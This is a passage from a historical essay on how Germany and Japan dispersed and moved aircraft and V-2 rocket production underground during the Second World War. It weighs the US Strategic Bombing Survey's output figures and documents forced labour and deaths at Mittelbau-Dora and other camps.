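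*The Jägerstab*, an account of the Fighter Staff by the memorial group Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern, states that more than a third of all prisoners fit for work were soon working on underground relocation. Bräutigam, Eschebach and colleagues (2009), in *GedenkstättenRundbrief 149*, estimate that about 400,000 camp prisoners were doing forced labour in autumn 1944 and 700,000 by January 1945. Together these figures imply that well over 100,000 prisoners were working on underground relocation.

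At Neckarelz the SS turned the village primary school into a camp for the first 500 men, who did construction work for Goldfisch. The SS later sent the camp's prisoners on a death march to Dachau, according to the 45 Aid Society, a charity connected with young Holocaust survivors who came to Britain. Mercedes-Benz Group's *75th anniversary of the end of World War II* states that companies paid four to eight marks a day for each prisoner, all of which went to the camp. An ordinary worker earned about as much in four to eight hours.

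The finished plants also used forced labour. At the Böhme bearing works, 120 women, most of them from Ukraine, worked twelve-hour shifts, while German women worked eight-hour shifts. At Leonberg in south-west Germany, prisoners made parts for the Me 262 in a motorway tunnel. According to a plaque quoted in Muzeum Tarnów's *Leonberg (memorial)*, they worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and 398 died in the camp and many more in death camps and on death marches.

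The toll was far higher at Leitmeritz in Bohemia, where the SS used prisoners to build and run underground factories. *Leitmeritz concentration camp* puts the deaths there at about 4,500. The camp's records show 150 deaths through November 1944, then 706 in December, 934 in January and 862 in February. Most of the deaths therefore came in the last months of the war, too late for the factories to have made much difference to its outcome.

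### What the rock cost

At the Survey's request, Messerschmitt officials compared two of their own plants, a forest factory at Gauting and an underground one at Kematen.

| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Productive space planned | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Productive space built | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Other space planned | 100,000 sq ft | 41,600 sq ft |
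| Other space built | 100,000 sq ft | none |
| Construction time planned | 2 months | 8 months |
| Construction time taken | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Productive workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | none |

Each productive square foot cost about 12 marks at Gauting and 151 at Kematen. The difference is partly because Kematen was unfinished. If Messerschmitt had completed all 45,000 square feet without spending another mark, each would still have cost about 91 marks, nearly eight times as much as at Gauting.

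Kematen's advantage was that work never stopped for raids. Assuming the 72-hour week that Saur had introduced, a month contained about 312 working hours, of which Gauting lost roughly 16 per cent. Its 1,200 workers still put in about 314,000 hours a month, against 227,000 for the 729 at Kematen. At one mark an hour, Gauting's lost time cost about 60,000 marks a month in wages. Kematen had cost 3,376,000 marks more to build, enough to pay those lost wages for nearly five years. Gauting was also ready at least eight months sooner.

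This calculation leaves out the damage a successful raid would have done. Gauting, unlike Kematen, was safe only while it stayed hidden. The figures also came from officials of a company that had already decided in favour of forest factories. Even so, the gap is too wide for moderate errors to reverse. For light assembly work that a company could hide, moving underground was a very expensive way to avoid air-raid alarms. The comparison is less useful for engine plants, which were less suited to the woods.

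### Concrete bunkers

Hitler had favoured bunker factories from the start. The idea revived in spring 1944, when Xaver Dorsch, the head of the state construction body Organisation Todt, took charge of building in Speer's ministry. A bunker avoided many of a mine's faults. Its designers could choose a site near a railway, lay out the floors to suit the work and put a complete production line inside. According to Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Underground relocations and workplaces*, each plant was meant to build about 300 aircraft a month, with up to 10,000 people on a shift.

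The design extended the idea of the submarine pen. Each bunker was to be a concrete dome about 80 feet high, with three or four floors and about a million square feet of space. Its shell would be 20 to 30 feet thick, roughly twice as thick as the pens' roofs, and curved to deflect bombs. According to Gilbert, builders used a hill of the right shape to support the dome during construction. They poured concrete over the hill and then dug out the earth from underneath.

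Accounts differ on how far the programme got. Gilbert counted eleven bunkers planned and five started, while the memorial group counts six planned, three of them begun around Landsberg, in the Kaufering area. The Survey and Gilbert agree that two bunkers, one at Kaufering and one at Mühldorf, were about half finished when the war ended. The memorial group says the Kaufering bunker, code-named *Weingut II*, was 70 per cent complete. The higher figure may refer only to the concrete shell, which would still have needed floors, services and machines.

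The SS brought some 23,500 prisoners, most of them Jewish, to the Landsberg and Kaufering camps to work on the sites there, and more than 8,000 to the camps at Mühldorf. Steel and cement ran short in the last months of the war, much as Speer had warned in 1943 when he said that bunkers would overload the construction industry. Work on two of the three Landsberg bunkers stopped before the end of the war, while work on the third, Weingut II, continued until April 1945. The Germans completed none of the bunkers.

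## The Mittelwerk rocket factory

Most of Germany's underground plants opened too late or worked too badly to produce much. The main exception was the Mittelwerk ("central works"), which occupied tunnels under the Kohnstein hill, near Nordhausen in central Germany. It assembled the V-2, a ballistic missile about 45 feet long that weighed more than 13 tons at launch and had a range of about 200 miles. From the autumn of 1944 the plant built about 20 a day.

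### The raid on Peenemünde

The German army developed the V-2 at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. It was about to start mass production there and was preparing two more assembly plants, at Friedrichshafen and Wiener Neustadt. Soon after one in the morning on 18 August 1943, RAF bombers attacked Peenemünde. The National Collection of Aerial Photography, a British archive, gives their load as 1,600 tons of high explosive and 250 tons of incendiaries.

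In its raid on Peenemünde, the RAF wanted to kill the engineers as well as wreck the buildings. Targeting errors put many of the bombs on a camp for foreign workers, according to *Engineering Consent* (Petersen 2005), a history of the Peenemünde staff. Between 500 and 600 workers died, because the camp had no shelters and the nearest trenches were outside the fence. In the employees' housing estate, 178 of nearly 4,000 residents died. They included Thiel, the head of rocket propulsion, whom Petersen considers the only irreplaceable loss. The assembly plant had only minor damage, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey thought the raid had delayed development by perhaps two months.

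The Peenemünde raid did more to change where the Germans built the V-2. Allied bombers had already hit factories at Friedrichshafen and Wiener Neustadt that summer. The British did not know that Friedrichshafen was involved with the V-2, and the Americans were trying to stop aircraft production at Wiener Neustadt, but the three attacks convinced Hitler that the Allies had found the programme. Within a week of the Peenemünde raid, Himmler persuaded him to move production to a bombproof site and staff it with concentration camp prisoners, who could not talk to anyone outside. Grigorieff's *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, an enthusiast's history that draws on the main scholarly works, dates the choice of the Kohnstein site to 26 August. The first 107 prisoners arrived two days later.

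### Tunnels dug for another purpose

Officials could decide this quickly because miners had already been digging the tunnels for about seven years. The Survey reported that a private company began them in 1936 and that they were first used to store oil and gasoline. According to Petersen, the company was a subsidiary of the chemical firm I.G. Farben and was mining calcium sulphate. In 1938 a state company called Wifo agreed to pay part of the mining costs in return for space to store its fuel reserves.

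Turning the tunnels into a factory seems to have taken far more than the minor changes the Survey described. One of the two main tunnels did not yet reach the south side of the hill, and Neufeld's *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* describes how prisoners had to remove the storage tanks and then blast the rest of the way through. The Survey's investigators saw the plant only after it was finished, which may be why they underrated the work.

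The finished plant was laid out like a slightly bent ladder. Two roughly parallel tunnels, each about 5,700 feet long, ran through the hill, and 47 cross tunnels joined them (other accounts give 44 or 46). The main tunnels were about 35 feet wide and 25 feet high, and the cross tunnels were a little smaller. The ground above the tunnels was 140 to 200 feet thick. By the end of the war the usable area was about 1.2 million square feet, more than twice what Daimler-Benz had planned for its Goldfisch engine plant.

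Standard-gauge railway tracks ran into both main tunnels, so workers could load finished weapons onto wagons out of sight. Large metal ducts carried temperature-controlled air to every tunnel, and the Survey rated the ventilation and lighting excellent. White waterproof paint covered most of the rock and reflected the light. Some cross tunnels had a second floor of planks on steel beams, which held spare parts close to where workers would fit them. Electricity came from stations at Bleicherode and Sondershausen, about ten miles away, though some transformers were inside the hill.

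### How workers assembled a V-2

Grigorieff reconstructs the assembly line mainly from the memories of surviving prisoners, so some details are uncertain. Parts came in along one main tunnel, A. Workers in the cross tunnels, or halls, inspected them and put together the larger sections. The other main tunnel, B, held the assembly line, which was about 2,300 feet long. Each rocket lay on a pair of four-wheeled railway bogies joined by a beam and moved south along one of two parallel tracks.

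Workers began with the middle of the rocket, which held two large tanks for alcohol and liquid oxygen. They then attached the engine, which included the combustion chamber and the turbine-driven pump that fed it. The tail came next, followed by the guidance compartment at the front. Some final tests, including those of the gyroscopes, required the rocket to be upright. Prisoners had dug Hall 41 well below the level of the main tunnels to make it more than 50 feet high for these tests. A crane lifted each rocket against a wall of inspection platforms. Launch crews fitted the warheads in the field.

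The tail was the hardest part of the rocket to make. Its sheet metal was fairly simple, but the small control units in its fins had to be made with the precision and cleanliness of an instrument workshop. Inspectors rejected many of these units, and saboteurs could easily let dust in.

The original plan was only to assemble rockets in the tunnels. Air attacks on suppliers made this too risky, so the plant took over most of the manufacturing, except for the pump and turbine, the fuel tanks and the control units. It never became self-contained. The V-2's designers had not made its parts fully interchangeable, and technicians had to match each combustion chamber to its pump and valves and test-fire the engine before final assembly. They did much of this in a quarry at Lehesten, about 80 miles to the south-east. Bulky parts such as tanks and fuselage sections were stored in depots above ground,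 one of them 13 miles away.

### How many rockets the plant built

The Survey had two sets of production figures. One was an estimate by Georg Rickhey, the plant's general director from April 1944, who separated the Mittelwerk's rockets from those of the pilot plant at Peenemünde. The other came from the records of Speer's ministry and covered all V-2s.

| | Rickhey: Mittelwerk | Rickhey: Peenemünde | Rickhey: total | Ministry: all V-2s |
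|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 1944 | 1,400 | 455 | 1,855 | 1,626 |
| September | 500 | 15 | 515 | 601 |
| October | 650 | 15 | 665 | 650 |
| November | 750 | 15 | 765 | 650 |
| December | 850 | 15 | 865 | 618 |
| January 1945 | 750 | – | 750 | 700 |
| February | 800 | – | 800 | 616 |
| March | 700 | – | 700 | 490 |
| Total | 6,400 | 515 | 6,915 | 5,951 |

Rickhey's total is 964 higher than the ministry's, and nearly three-quarters of the gap comes from the last four months. The Survey thought that his figures for 1945 were probably plans, while the ministry's from December onwards probably reflected what the plant could still build as the railways failed. Another 229 comes from the period before September. Rickhey put the Mittelwerk's output at exactly 250 in each of June, July and August 1944, although Hitler had ordered it cut to 156 a month in June. If output was cut as ordered,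 that would more than explain the 229.

The ministry's total is therefore better. Subtracting Rickhey's 515 for Peenemünde leaves about 5,400 rockets from the Mittelwerk. Grigorieff's figure of 4,575 for August 1944 to March 1945 is probably not independent, because it exactly equals the ministry's count from September plus Rickhey's 250 for August.

The peak rate was also lower than the Survey's reported maximum of about 900 a month, which Rickhey said was the goal at the time. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* states that the plant never reached 900 and built between 600 and 700 a month from September. The ministry's figure for the best month was 700.

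The Mittelwerk also assembled the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine. V-1 assembly began there in the summer of 1944, after American bombers had repeatedly attacked the Volkswagen factory that had been building them. Rickhey's figures for November to March add up to 8,450 V-1s, whereas the US Holocaust Memorial Museum gives 6,000. He seems to have overestimated production of both weapons.

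### Why it built fewer than planned

In July 1943, planners expected to build 2,000 V-2s a month. The company that ran the Mittelwerk had a contract for 12,000 but delivered fewer than half of them.

Faults in the rocket itself caused much of the early trouble. The first rockets left the assembly line on New Year's Eve 1943 and were so faulty that they came back almost immediately. The plant built 253 in May 1944, but about 80 per cent of the rockets fired at that time burst in the air before reaching their targets. Heat weakened the outer skin as the rocket fell back through the atmosphere, and the skin tore off. The Survey reported that engineers took three months to correct this, while Petersen says they overcame it only in late 1944. Rickhey estimated that the army fired about 3,000 V-2s in trials, which would be roughly half of all those built.

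Materials also limited production. The Survey thought the goal was lowered to 900 because Germany could spare only so much sheet metal, liquid oxygen and alcohol. Distillers made the alcohol largely from potatoes grown in the east, and the Soviet advance reduced the supply. The Survey estimated that bombing indirectly reduced V-weapon production by about 20 per cent, by interrupting deliveries of sheet steel from the Ruhr and of components from other factories. In the last months the railways could no longer reliably bring parts in or take rockets out. Work in the tunnels stopped on 1 April 1945, ten days before American troops arrived.

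Very little of this shortfall came from working underground. But space was limited, and the Fighter Staff wanted aircraft engines made in safety. In the late spring of 1944, Junkers took over about 40 per cent of the tunnels, at the northern end, to make its newest piston engine and the jet engine of the Me 262. The V-2 line had to squeeze into the remaining halls. Junkers told the Survey that moving into the hill set back its engine production by three months. It was moving a product it already made in quantity, so it lost output while the machines were in transit. The V-2 had barely entered production in August 1943, so moving it delayed the start but interrupted very little output.

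### Hours of work per rocket

Rickhey estimated that, once the plant had its tools in place, the 100th V-2 took 17,000 man-hours, the 1,000th took 7,500, and the 10,000th would have taken 3,500. This pattern is called a learning curve, in which the hours per unit fall by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles.

If the hours for rocket number *n* are 17,000 × (*n*/100)^−b, the estimate of 3,500 hours for the 10,000th rocket gives b ≈ 0.34. Doubling *n* then multiplies the hours by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, so each doubling saved about 21 per cent. The estimate for the 1,000th rocket fits this curve well, since it implies a saving of 22 per cent per doubling up to that rocket and a little over 20 per cent after it.

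The last point is a projection, since nobody built a 10,000th V-2. On this curve, the Mittelwerk's final rockets took about 4,300 hours of work each. As a rough check, about 9,100 people averaging 70 hours a week worked some 2.8 million hours a month, or about 4,200 per rocket at 650 rockets a month. Some of that time went into V-1s, so the true figure for work in the tunnels was lower, but Rickhey's estimates are roughly the right size.

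He also said that the pilot plant at Peenemünde had needed between 20,000 and 10,000 hours per rocket, over a run of about 500. The curve gives 9,800 hours for the Mittelwerk's 500th rocket. The tunnels therefore seem to have made little difference to how fast the workforce learned. The hours fell so far because one plant built thousands of the same rocket.

### The prisoners of Mittelbau-Dora

The move was fast because the SS was willing to work prisoners to death. The SS called the camp at the Kohnstein "Dora" and at first ran it as a branch of Buchenwald. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *lebendig begraben* ("buried alive") records more than 3,000 prisoners there by the end of September 1943, more than 6,800 a month later and more than 10,500 by Christmas. Kammler, who ran the conversion, put off building barracks to keep labour on the tunnels.

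The prisoners therefore lived inside the hill. They slept in four cross tunnels, in wooden bunks four levels high, next to where others were still blasting. The two shifts worked twelve hours each, so the bunks were never empty. Dust and fumes filled the air, water was scarce, and the only toilets were oil barrels cut in half. Some prisoners did not see daylight for months. Teams of prisoners dragged in the machinery from Peenemünde and Wiener Neustadt, mostly without mechanical help. Petersen cites one survivor's estimate that they had unloaded nearly 1,300 railway wagons by the end of February 1944.

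Pneumonia, tuberculosis, typhoid and dysentery spread quickly. Registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 172 in November, 669 in January and 721 in March. Nearly 2,900 prisoners died at Dora between October and March, and the SS sent another 3,000 dying prisoners to the camps at Majdanek and Bergen-Belsen, where hardly any survived. About 17,500 people had arrived by early April, so the conversion killed roughly one in three.

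By mid-December 1943, Peenemünde had also sent more than 700 of its staff, including engineers. Earlier that year its production chief, Arthur Rudolph, had visited an aircraft factory that used camp prisoners and had come back in favour of using them. Petersen shows that civilian managers set the factory's policies and controlled how it used prisoners inside the tunnels, while the SS ran the camp. After the war, Peenemünde veterans nevertheless blamed the SS for what happened at Dora.

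Conditions improved in the spring of 1944, when the digging ended and the survivors moved into barracks outside the tunnels. The managers now needed people who could solder and weld. They chose mainly educated western Europeans for the assembly line, gave them shoes and paid bonuses in camp currency. The Survey counted about 6,000 prisoners and 3,100 Germans working for the Mittelwerk company. In June its directors still had to order German employees not to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp instruments. *Slave Labor*, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, puts the number of deaths at Dora at 995 for the seven months to November 1944.

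The improvement did not extend to most of the prisoners in the area. In October 1944 Dora became the centre of a separate camp system called Mittelbau, which grew to about 40 subcamps. Most of the subcamps' prisoners were digging more underground factories, none of which the Germans finished. In March 1945 the system held about 40,000 prisoners. Fewer than 6,000 prisoners at the main camp worked in production, as did those at a few small subcamps.

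Deaths rose again that winter, when food supplies failed and the SS brought in about 15,000 prisoners from Auschwitz and Gross-Rosen, many of them close to death. The University of Alabama in Huntsville counts about 5,000 deaths between late December and late March. The SS also hanged prisoners for alleged sabotage or resistance, some of them from the crane in Hall 41, and made their fellow workers watch. It killed 57 Soviet prisoners on one day in March.

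Deaths in the last phase, the April evacuation, are the hardest to count. The University of Alabama in Huntsville gives more than 3,000 deaths on the marches, which may cover only prisoners from Dora itself. The historian Jens-Christian Wagner estimates more than 8,000 for the evacuation, a figure the US Holocaust Memorial Museum uses. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Numbers of the Dead* estimates 10,000 for April and May.

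In all, the SS deported about 60,000 people to the Mittelbau camps. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Final Tally* concludes that at least 20,000 of them died, and the memorial considers 20,000 almost certainly too low. The memorial's book of the dead lists 11,089 names, but leaves out most of those whom the SS sent away to die or killed on the marches. Neufeld estimates 20,000 to 25,000 deaths.

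Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2 programme at the Mittelwerk, or nearly two for every V-2 the plant built. He attributes most of the rest to the Fighter Staff's tunnelling projects. The V-2 killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side, about half as many as died making it at the Mittelwerk.

### What the Allies could have attacked

No Allied aircraft attacked the tunnels. The Survey considered the plant almost invulnerable and doubted that any raid, however well executed, could have stopped it for long. The railway lines, tunnel entrances, barracks and some transformers were exposed, but the Germans could probably have repaired them. The Survey thought destroying the two power stations would have interrupted production for a while.

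The supply of parts was well protected too. The planners wanted three sources for each component made outside the tunnels, so that any two could make up for the loss of the third. Raids on Friedrichshafen, which made V-weapon parts, caused damage but no loss of production because other factories kept up the supply.

The one exception was the pump and turbine unit, which forced alcohol and oxygen into the engine and came only from a factory at Jenbach in Austria. The planners had not managed to set up a second source because the work required rare precision machines and exceptionally skilled people. Every V-2 needed one of these units, and the Survey judged that destroying the factory might have held the programme back considerably. British and American intelligence had estimated V-weapon production to within 10 per cent of the German ministry's own figures, but never discovered how much depended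 on Jenbach.

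## What the moves cost in output

The Mittelwerk lost little output by moving because it had barely started production. Most aircraft factories were already working at a high rate when they dispersed, so moving reduced the number of aircraft they finished. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft division estimated that bombing deprived Germany of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and attributed about half of that loss to dispersal.

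### How the Survey made its estimate

The investigators compared German factories' output with the targets in official programmes. The programmes changed often, so the investigators joined parts of successive ones into a single curve of planned output. They then subtracted actual production from this curve and treated the whole difference as a direct or indirect result of bombing.

| Type of aircraft | Share of the shortfall | Aircraft short of plan |
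|---|---|---|
| Fighters with one engine | 63% | 11,662 |
| Fighters with two engines | 15% | 2,691 |
| Transport aircraft | 7% | 1,380 |
| Bombers of all sizes | 6% | 1,170 |
| Training aircraft | 6% | 1,128 |
| Gliders and others | 3% | 461 |
| All types | 100% | 18,492 |

In its conclusions the Survey rounded the total shortfall to 18,000 aircraft. German records show that the industry built about 53,000 in the same 18 months, so it would have built about 71,000 if it had met its plans. The shortfall was about 25 per cent of planned output, and the half attributed to dispersal, about 9,000 aircraft, was about 13 per cent.

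Those 9,000 include both the output that factories lost while their machines were in transit and the output they lost afterward because scattered plants worked less efficiently. The investigators did not separate the two. The inefficiency lasts as long as the plants stay scattered, so the figure would probably have kept growing in a longer war.

The Survey thought Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left its factories where they were, so it did not conclude that dispersal had been a mistake. By its figures, Germany lost about 9,000 aircraft to the destruction of plants and about 9,000 more to dispersal itself. If the Survey was right, an industry that stayed put would have lost at least 18,000 to the destruction of plants, and dispersal prevented at least as many losses as it caused. But this depends on how heavily the Allies would have kept bombing intact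 factories after the spring of 1944, which nobody can know.

### How reliable the estimate is

The estimate depends heavily on the German plans, which are more credible because the industry had a good record of meeting them. The Survey found that production was close to plan from 1942 until the raids of autumn 1943, although annual output rose by 64 per cent between 1942 and 1943. The industrialist Frydag said that firms could have met the later programmes too without the bombing. He had an obvious reason to blame bombs rather than managers, but the earlier record gives his opinion some support.

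Output of twin-engine fighters fell short of plan partly because the 1944 plans expected factories to turn out the Me 262 jet in large numbers soon, which the Survey called optimistic. The investigators thought an established Messerschmitt plant could have got the jet into production sooner than the scattered and underground sites did, so dispersal deserves part of the blame. But such a new aircraft might well have fallen behind schedule anywhere.

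Some of the industry's other difficulties would have existed without bombing. The armed forces took Germany's best workers, and Hitler's insistence on the V-1 and V-2 at times seriously disrupted the supply of labour and materials for aircraft. Shortages of materials seem to have mattered less than shortages of skilled workers. The investigators found little evidence that a lack of engines, equipment or basic materials critically reduced the number of finished aircraft before the end of 1944.

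A more basic problem is that bombing raised the plans themselves, because Germany decided to build many more fighters to oppose the bombers. *Attrition over the Reich*, a history of the German air force from September 1943 to March 1944, reports that the American threat was already influencing fighter production when it was only just emerging. Without the bombing, the programmes would probably have called for fewer fighters, so the 18,000 aircraft that Germany wanted and failed to get are not a good measure of what it would have built if it had not been bombed.

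Even a modest error in the plans greatly changes the estimated loss, because the loss is the difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose that, without bombing, the industry would have built only 90 per cent of the planned 71,000 aircraft. Potential output falls to 63,900 and the loss to 10,900, or 17 per cent. Dispersal's half of that loss is 5,450 aircraft, or about 9 per cent of potential output instead of 13 per cent.

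The equal split between destroyed plants and dispersal is even less certain. The Survey called it the best estimate that could be made but showed no calculation. If dispersal caused a third of the original 18,000, it reduced output by about 8 per cent of its potential, and if it caused two-thirds, by about 17 per cent.

There may be no correct way to divide the lost output between dispersal and the attacks on transport. Production fell furthest behind plan after the summer of 1944, when the aircraft industry was no longer a primary target and attacks on transport were increasing. Scattered factories depended on trains far more than a single large plant did. Dispersal would therefore have reduced output less if the railways had kept running, and the attacks on railways would have done less harm if the industry had not dispersed.

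The estimate also leaves out other losses because it counts only aircraft that were never built. The Organisation Todt and Speer's ministry carried out major repairs at bombed factories, and the Survey did not charge that work to the aircraft industry. The figure of 18,000 aircraft also excludes the millions of man-hours spent digging underground plants. These workers could have built other things, so Germany gave up more output to protect its factories than the aircraft figures show.

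*allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), a blog post, argues that Speer and Saur may have inflated the production figures, because the Survey could not trace 17,000 of the reported aircraft. If the two men invented some of the 1944 output, the true shortfall was more than 18,000 and the recovery was less impressive. But the missing aircraft are weak evidence of fraud on that scale, since real aircraft could also have gone untraced.

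The production records of two fighters show roughly how much an early move helped. FW 190 production stayed close to plan until the raids on Focke-Wulf's four eastern towns in late 1943. The Survey judged the resulting loss small, and output reached about 1,400 a month in August and September 1944. Raids on Regensburg, Leipzig and Wiener Neustadt seriously damaged Me 109 production that same autumn and winter, and the industry never made up the losses. Focke-Wulf had moved its fighter assembly before the heavy raids began, whereas Messerschmitt had stayed at Regensburg. The comparison suggests that moving early helped, but it does not account for how heavily the Allies bombed each group of plants, and Focke-Wulf may have benefited more from distance than from having four sites.

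### Why output still rose

German factories delivered 39,807 aircraft in 1944, 56 per cent more than in 1943. Monthly output more than doubled between February and July, while the industry was dispersing its plants. Saur's backlog of half-finished work and the increases approved in 1943 explain part of this rise. According to the Survey, production began to climb in March at the rate the October 1943 plan had set for January, so by this measure the winter raids had delayed the increase by about two months.

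The other main reason was spare capacity. Until early 1943 the industry used less than half of its plant and machines, and the Survey concluded that output could have at least doubled without new plant. Most factories worked a single shift of only 50 to 60 hours a week.

The recovery after Big Week shows how valuable this was. Gilbert reported in Engineering and Science Monthly that the leaders of the aircraft programme thought the raids had destroyed three-quarters of the capacity at three-quarters of the fighter plants, and expected scheduled output to fall by half for about two and a half months. Instead, single-engine fighter production rose by 30 per cent in March and had trebled by September.

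Taken literally, the leaders' estimate means that 56 per cent of fighter capacity was gone. If managers ran two shifts of 72 hours a week each, the machines in the remaining 44 per cent could run 144 hours a week, 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as before, and supply 105 to 126 per cent of the old machine-hours. Workers were available for the second shift because the raids had wrecked the machines they used to operate. No factory could keep up 144 hours a week for long without breakdowns, but the calculation shows how an industry that lost half its plant could still produce more than half its old output.

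Spare capacity also reduced the output lost to dispersal, because it let factories run the extra shifts that built up stocks before a move. An industry already running its machines day and night would have lost output as soon as it shut down the first one to move it.

The change to smaller aircraft explains only part of the rise in the number built. An Me 109 airframe weighed about 2,600 pounds and that of a Ju 88 bomber about 12,000, so switching from bombers to fighters could raise the number of aircraft without raising their total weight. Fighters went from 18 per cent of airframe weight in December 1942 to 72 per cent in December 1944. But the Survey found that between February and July 1944, the months of fastest growth, the number of aircraft rose by 109 per cent and their total airframe weight by 98 per cent, which means the average aircraft became only about 5 per cent lighter.

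Weight is also an imperfect measure. American agencies had found that the cost of building an aircraft varied with its weight to the power of two-thirds. A Ju 88 airframe weighed 4.6 times as much as an Me 109 airframe, so by that rule it cost only about 2.8 times as much to build. The industry saved some work by building fighters instead of bombers, but less than the difference in weight suggests.

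Later research has looked for causes that predate Saur. Okazaki (2010), in *Supplier Networks and Aircraft Production in Wartime Japan*, summarises work by the economic historians Budraß, Scherner and Streb, who used audit reports from the major German aircraft firms. They attributed the growth in output mainly to learning-by-doing, as workers built more of the same aircraft, and to greater outsourcing to suppliers. The Survey had also noticed the learning. It reported that three aircraft families made up 74 per cent of the number built in 1944, and that German firms had got further along the learning curve than American firms had with any of their models. But it gave much more weight to earlier planning, spare capacity and emergency measures.

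Outsourcing to suppliers also spreads production over many sites, yet in Germany it seems to have increased output, probably because suppliers could specialise and add their capacity while the main plant kept working. A firm that dispersed in 1944 had to take a working factory apart and rebuild it in borrowed buildings with too few supervisors. The lost output therefore probably came more from moving plant already in use, hurriedly and during a war, than from spreading the work.

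### Output per worker

Efficiency fell, though the production totals don't show it. The Survey divided the weight of airframes, plus an allowance for spare parts, by the number of workers, including those in occupied countries. Each worker produced about one pound of airframe a day in 1941 and about 1.5 pounds in the summer of 1943. The figure fell during the raids later that year. Under the Fighter Staff it recovered to only 1.4 pounds in July 1944, then declined substantially. The investigators blamed most of the later decline on the dispersal system, which had overloaded transport until materials and parts no longer arrived on time.

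The July figure understates the fall in hourly output because people were working longer. If the average week rose from 55 hours to 72, a worker producing 1.4 pounds of airframe a day made about 29 per cent less per hour than one producing 1.5 pounds in 1943. The true fall was probably smaller, since some workers did not work 72 hours and fighters take more work per pound than bombers. Frydag thought dispersal had required 20 per cent more workers, which would reduce output per worker by 17 per cent. The two estimates are compatible, but dispersal was not the only cause of the fall. Firms had also replaced skilled men with older men, foreign workers and prisoners. Workers lost less than 5 per cent of their working time to air raids.

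A comparison with the United States is less useful for judging dispersal. After adjusting for the size and number of aircraft, the Survey found American production 20 to 40 per cent more efficient than German production from 1941 to 1943 and about 110 per cent more efficient in 1944. It attributed the wider gap to a German decline, caused mainly by bombing, and a near doubling of American efficiency. A rise of 50 to 75 per cent in American efficiency would have widened the gap this much on its own, so the near doubling was large enough to explain the whole change.

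German aircraft production was also smaller than the number of aircraft suggests. Measured by airframe weight, the whole industry's monthly output was never more than twice the peak output of Willow Run, a Ford bomber plant in the United States. Three other American plants, in Seattle, Long Beach and San Diego, together built far more than Germany and the countries it occupied did at their peak.

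Some of the German inefficiency long predated the bombing. Labour was cheap, so firms used a lot of it. Most airframe contracts paid a company its costs plus a percentage, so higher costs brought higher profits. Firms had also failed to develop special-purpose machines for mass-producing parts. The Survey pointed out that this waste left managers much room for improvement, which they used to maintain production under attack.

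### Japan's late dispersal

Japan had much less room to increase output. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the Pacific war describes a small, new industrial economy with little idle plant and few people experienced in mass production. Aircraft output peaked at 2,572 in September 1944, before the main bombing campaign began. Engine production had started to decline in the middle of that year because the alloys for special steels were running short.

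B-29 bombers began regular raids from the Mariana Islands at the end of November 1944. By 9 March 1945 they had dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs on Japan, and fewer than 10 per cent had hit the target areas. By comparison, the Eighth Air Force dropped 47,671 tons on the German aircraft industry over the whole war. But nearly all the early raids on Japan targeted aircraft plants, mainly the engine works. The Survey found that the raids convinced the Japanese that these works would eventually be destroyed, and this set off a hasty dispersal of the whole industry.

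The Japanese had made few such moves earlier because the armed forces constantly needed more aircraft. When the factories had to move, the tunnels and buildings were not ready, and many of the new sites lacked roads, railway spurs and power connections. The Survey reported that the decline in engine production then became precipitous. Germany had at least made a general study of dispersal in 1942, and its firms had been learning to move plants since the Bremen raids.

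Some companies were also recovering from other damage. An earthquake and American bombing both hit Mitsubishi's aircraft works in Nagoya in December 1944. According to Okazaki, the company then scattered the works over several prefectures and split its management into four establishments.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Kawanishi Aircraft Co* (1947) describes one dispersal programme. Kawanishi, the tenth-largest Japanese aircraft builder, had four main plants in the Osaka and Kobe area. It began dispersing the largest, at Naruo, in October 1944 and the others early in 1945. The company planned to use 32 main sites, including tunnels, schools, woollen mills, the basements of department stores and the space under elevated railways. Its officials estimated that dispersal had reduced production by 20 per cent by the end of the war, when the programme was only about half complete.

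Transport was the main bottleneck. Factories of every kind were moving at the same time, the railways could not carry everything, and there were too few lorries to carry the rest. When a Kawanishi workshop was in transit, the company could not always get the same part from a subcontractor, because the subcontractor was often moving too. In Germany, Focke-Wulf had been able to borrow tail assemblies from other firms when it lost its own supply.

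American bombers hit many of these plants during their moves, so the plants lost output first to the move and then to the bombing. At the Mitsubishi engine works in Nagoya, dispersal had already reduced output to 129 engines in March 1945, according to *The All-Out B-29 Attack*, a chapter of the US official history. A raid on 7 April destroyed 90 per cent of the facilities, and the works built only 15 engines that month and 44 in the rest of the war. Kawanishi had started to disperse its plant at Himeji when the plant lost all of its machine tools in a single raid in June.

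Military depots that built and repaired aircraft provide some evidence of how moving affected output where there was little bombing. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Army Air Arsenal and Navy Air Depots* (1947) covers five of them. In 1944 one of these, the First Naval Air Depot north-east of Tokyo, began sending important equipment to 17 places in the surrounding countryside. That move was only 20 per cent complete when it ended, and it had almost no effect on the depot's work. In 1945 the depot began moving to two underground sites. Production had dropped by about 20 per cent by the time that move was 55 per cent complete.

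Other depots moved most of their work before the bombers arrived. At the Eleventh Naval Air Depot, near Kure, the Survey thought that dispersal might have reduced production as much as the air attacks did. The Army Air Arsenal at Tachikawa lost more production to dispersal than to direct attack. These depots built less than 4 per cent of Japan's aircraft, but Okazaki quotes the Survey's finding that, across the whole industry, dismantling plants, moving them and restarting production reduced output more than direct air attacks did.

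In July 1945, the last full month of the war, airframe production was 40 per cent of its 1944 peak and engine production 25 per cent. The Survey estimated that bomb damage and dispersal together had reduced physical capacity by 60 per cent for airframes and 75 per cent for engines, the same percentages by which output had fallen. One would expect this match in an industry without spare capacity, although the Survey may have used one set of figures to estimate the other.

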